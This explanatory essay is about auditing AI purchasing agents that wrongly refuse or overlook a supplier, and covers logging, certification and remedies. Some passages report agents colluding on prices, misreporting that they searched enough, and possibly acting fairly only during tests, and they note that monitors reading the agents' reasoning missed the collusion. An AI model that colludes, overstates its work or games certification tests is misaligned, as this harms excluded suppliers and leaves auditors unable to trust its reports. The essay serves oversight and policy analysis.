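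*AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks the reason an agent gives below internal logs, repeat runs and confirmation from outsiders. Checking that reason means running the agent again, and the survey cites research in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Without knowing the model version, an auditor can't tell whether a different answer comes from chance or from an update. Developers would also have to keep old versions available, which they may not want to do.

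The record must also survive until somebody needs it. US broker-dealers must store electronic records where nobody can overwrite them, or keep a trail from which they can recreate the original of any altered record. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Six months would be too short for an agent that buys valves twice a year, because the log might contain only one relevant decision.

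### Offers that nobody opened

An agent that opens 200 of a directory's 5,000 entries and buys from one firm may log 199 refusals and leave out the 4,800 suppliers it never looked at. If no agent ever opens the valve maker's entry, no log will contain a refusal of it.

Agents often stop searching early. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents hired contractors and ordered restaurant meals for customers. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses in their search results, however many results they received. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they got, which *PriceBench* (2026) describes as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The simulation used 2025 models, but *CAVEAT* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent shopping tests. Agents that chose a poor product had often compared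 only a few visible options. Successful agents searched more widely, but both groups often said they had searched enough, so an agent's claim to have done so is weak evidence that it did.

Recording unopened offers need not take much storage. For each search, the software could save the query, the results in order and where the agent stopped. For unsolicited offers, it could save the arrival time and whether the agent opened the message. Only the directory's operator can supply the names of suppliers that never appeared in the results.

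A supplier's entry can go unopened by all twelve agents by chance, so that alone is not suspicious. If each agent opened 200 of the 5,000 entries at random, about 3,060 would go unopened by all twelve (5,000 × 0.96¹²). If all twelve opened the same 200 entries, 4,800 would go unopened. Each distributor's log would contain 200 opened entries in either case.

### Who could run the audit

Four parties already hold some of the evidence. The comparison below is mostly inference, although Reid and colleagues note that collusion between agents usually benefits the firms that deploy them.

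| Auditor | What it can see | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Each distributor | Its own agent's log and instructions, and its rebate contracts | It may profit from the exclusion, and a supplier could use its findings in court |
| The marketplace | Every buyer's searches, offers and messages on its platform | Large sellers may bring it more revenue, and its own rankings may be at fault |
| The model developer | How its model treats one supplier across many customers, if their contracts let it look | Finding a fault could cost it customers or expose it to claims |
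| A regulator | Whatever the law allows it to demand from the others | Political pressure may influence which cases it takes |

Even a distributor that wants to find an exclusion may struggle. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that ordinary monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The marketplace can see the pattern best, but it can't see rebates that distributors negotiate elsewhere. The developer can find a fault in its own model but would miss one in a shared directory. A regulator could obtain all of this evidence, but probably long after the valve maker lost its customers.

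The least bad arrangement is probably an independent auditor that receives records from every distributor and answers to a regulator. The auditor would choose which replays to run, but the distributors would still run them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that an AI agent do much of this kind of work, using only records it cannot change. The auditing agent should run on a different model from the buying agents, or it might misread the same safety certificate they did and confirm their mistake.

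### Joining records across firms

Reid and colleagues offer the most detailed guidance on audits that involve several organisations. Their August 2026 framework, funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by the rules that agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The third is the open internet, where agents encounter unfamiliar agents and no authority sets common rules.

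If the twelve distributors buy through one platform, its rules could require each to sign its agent's records cryptographically and add them to a shared log that reveals tampering. A common identity system would link each agent to its distributor. An investigator could then combine the twelve records. A signature would show that a distributor stands by an entry, though the entry could still be false. The platform would also monitor all the agents together for patterns that no participant can see. Reid and colleagues want the rules to make such controls compulsory where agents might collude, because colluding firms would otherwise have little reason to adopt them.

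Much of this audit fails if the agents find suppliers through ordinary web search. Nobody can compel the distributors to join a shared log, and the infrastructure for monitoring agents across the open internet does not yet exist. Supplier reputations could come from pooled reports that agents write about one another, with no operator responsible for the scores. The valve maker would then depend on a regulator's legal powers or on each distributor's goodwill.

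Applying the framework to refusals is an inference, and one of its tools suits them poorly. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which automatically pause agents when their joint behaviour looks dangerous. Pausing twelve buying agents to protect one valve maker would also stop their orders to every other supplier.

### Certifying agents before they buy

An audit finds an exclusion after the exclusion has done some damage. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that agents should have to pass a behavioural test before making decisions that affect markets. The researchers put two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model into Calvano's pricing market, where the competitive price is about $1.47. The agents charged $1.67 on average when told to maximise profit, and $1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. In the second case, their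 pricing became so erratic that profits fell.

The researchers then altered the model's internal activity as it reasoned. Depending on the direction of the change, the agents priced almost competitively or colluded strongly. Another model read the agents' reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. The researchers conclude that neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's reasoning is reliable evidence of collusion, which leaves only the agent's behaviour. Their evidence about instructions may not apply to stronger models, since GPT-5.4 responded better to prompts against collusion.

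They propose that certifiers keep the tests off the public internet and change them often, judge agents by the prices and profits they achieve, and test them against varied opponents. A certificate would apply to one fixed set of instructions, and later changes to the agent would void it.

A common objection is that test markets are too simple. The researchers reply that this objection would rule out any simulation, and that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This reply is only partly convincing, because real markets also have features that make collusion harder, such as changing costs. Another objection is that people can legally follow a rival's prices, so software should be allowed to do the same. The researchers answer that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain, and agents may not find it hard.

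They argue that existing law is insufficient because it relies on evidence of intent or agreement, which these agents did not leave. They also doubt technical fixes, because adding noise to their market did not reduce collusion. They don't trust competition between AI vendors, because firms gain from higher prices, or enforcement after the fact, because authorities can't punish violations they can't observe. Their strongest argument is the missing evidence, and it applies at least as well to refusals.

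Purchasing agents would need a different certification test. Certifiers could build a market that includes a sound, cheap newcomer and a larger rival that pays rebates, so that they know which refusals are unjustified. They would have to test agents in groups, because copying does not show up when an agent acts alone. Each distributor writes its own purchasing rules, so it would need a new certificate after every change unless the test covered a range of instructions. An agent might also recognise the test and treat newcomers fairly only during it. The researchers compare this risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests.

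### The danger in pooling refusals

Combining the twelve records creates a list of suppliers that nobody buys from. If buying agents can read this list, an agent that was about to try the valve maker has a new reason to refuse, and the audit spreads the exclusion it was meant to detect. If distributors pass the list around, it may resemble the lumber dealers' blacklist.

Even one firm's own records can have this effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing system that finds repeated problems in its negotiations with newly discovered suppliers. It might respond by requiring human review for every newly discovered supplier. The precaution is reasonable, but it also burdens new suppliers that have caused no problems.

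Pooled data can also help distributors that exclude a supplier for profit. They want to know whether any distributor is dealing with the supplier anyway, and they could learn this from a report that eleven of the twelve refuse the valve maker.

Competitors that pool data usually try to reduce such risks by delaying it, aggregating it or giving it to a third party. US authorities once recommended all three. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy group ITIF, describes a former "safety zone" for exchanges that were managed by a third party and used data more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%, and could not reveal any individual firm's data. The agencies have withdrawn this guidance. ITIF wants it restored, while the American Antitrust Institute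 opposes safety zones. In July 2026, the agencies were still revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

**Aggregation** works for general findings. An auditor could report that all twelve agents refused 320 of 5,000 suppliers without naming any of them. But if the report names a supplier, "twelve of twelve refused" reveals every distributor's decision. Aggregation also doesn't guarantee that an exchange is legal. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that in March the Justice Department rejected the argument that claimants must show an exchange of individual firms' data. The case concerned turkey producers that shared information through a benchmarking service.

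**Delay** makes the data less useful for punishing a defector. In the earlier example of exclusion for profit, distributors with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 had to notice a defector within four months. Data three months old would still let them enforce the exclusion, but data a year old would come too late. More patient distributors, with a factor of 0.99, could wait 50 months, but the valve maker might go bankrupt within a year.

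The RealPage settlement, which WSOC-TV reports a judge has approved, combines delay with other limits. Under the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software generally may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. The department relates these limits to the usual 12-month lease. A suitable delay for valves would similarly depend on how long supply contracts last.

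**Independent custody** is the only one of the three that lets an auditor investigate quickly and by name. The auditor could see current records while distributors saw only old, aggregated figures. But a custodian may be tempted to sell what it knows. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* asks the agencies to clarify how intermediaries may use members' raw data commercially. For data on refusals, the safest rule would be to ban commercial use. The auditor would tell each distributor only about its own agent and keep the pooled records where no buying agent could read them.

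### Matching remedies to causes

**Punishment.** Reports of cheating should expire, perhaps after two years, and suppliers should be able to have false ones corrected. Expiry does mean that a supplier that did cheat eventually gets another chance to sell bad valves. Corrections may also not reach every copy of a report. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives the example of a fictional trading agent that reads a false headline, stores the belief that a company is doing well and later buys its shares. Deleting the headline would leave the belief in place. A reviewer also has to withdraw the belief and find every decision that relied on it, which is possible only if the records link them.

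To discourage copying, distributors could let their agents read reports of burst valves and late deliveries but hide other buyers' refusals. They would lose some useful warnings, since a buyer may have left for a good reason that it never wrote down. Agents might also infer the hidden refusals from a supplier's low sales.

**Shared judgement.** In each purchasing round, each distributor could have a second, different model examine a random 5% of the suppliers its agent had refused or never opened. The chance that at least one of the twelve distributors' samples would include the valve maker is 46% in the first round (1 − 0.95¹²) and 91% after four. If an agent had opened 200 of 5,000 entries, the second model would have to examine about 250 suppliers each round, more than the agent had read.

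The second model should examine these suppliers separately, because agents can make worse choices from longer lists. In *Magentic Marketplace*, giving agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Random checks will not detect a fault that both models share.

**Profit.** A penalty has to outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. In the earlier example, each distributor made an extra $400 a month from the exclusion, or $9,600 over two years. If authorities detected one such scheme in four, the fine would have to exceed $38,400 per distributor. But large fines might lead honest distributors to buy from poor suppliers to avoid suspicion.

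A fine may also fail to change how the agents behave. In the certification experiments, another AI agent fined the sellers for collusion, and the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. Those fines were only a few per cent of profits, so larger ones might have worked better. In a real market the distributor would pay the fine, which would give it a reason to replace its agent or change the agent's instructions.

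### The valve maker's complaint

Suppose the valve maker complains to an independent auditor that holds all twelve distributors' records. The records show that three agents never opened the valve maker's entry in the directory. The other nine opened it and refused, and each recorded finding no safety certificate.

The auditor asks each of the nine distributors to replay its agent's decision 20 times with the certificate in plain text. Six agents now accept the valve maker nearly every time. Two still refuse, and their records cite a report of a burst valve. The auditor finds that the report concerns another firm with a similar name. The ninth agent accepts the valve maker only when its distributor removes a rival's rebate from the inputs.

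The auditor tells the developer which certificate format its model can't read. The auditor also asks whoever keeps the false report to correct it and to notify the distributors whose agents relied on it. It tells the valve maker about both the certificate problem and the report, whether or not the law entitles the firm to reasons. The valve maker can then post the certificate on its website in plain text the same day, without waiting for the developer.

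The auditor takes no action over the rebate, because one distributor may lawfully prefer a more profitable supplier. If all nine agents had changed their answers when the rebates disappeared, the auditor would have sent the file to the competition authority. The authority could then look for evidence that the replays can't provide, such as a promise from the rival that the other distributors would refuse too.

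The remaining three agents stopped reading before they reached the entry, so they made no error that anyone can correct. If each of their distributors has a 5% chance of checking the valve maker at random, the chance that at least one does so in the next purchasing round is about 14%.
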